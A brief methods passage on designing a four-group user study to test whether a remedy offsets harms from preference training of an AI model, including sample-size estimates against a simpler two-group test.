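Testing whether a remedy repairs damage from preference training requires a larger test with four groups, in which people use the model from before or after that training, with or without the remedy. The test measures whether the remedy helps users of the preference-trained version more than users of the earlier one. Detecting a five-point difference in the remedy's benefit requires about 900 people per group, or 3,600 in all, which is twice as many per group as a two-group test. A developer who only wants to know whether the remedy helps its current users can run the two-group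 test on the model it already offers.
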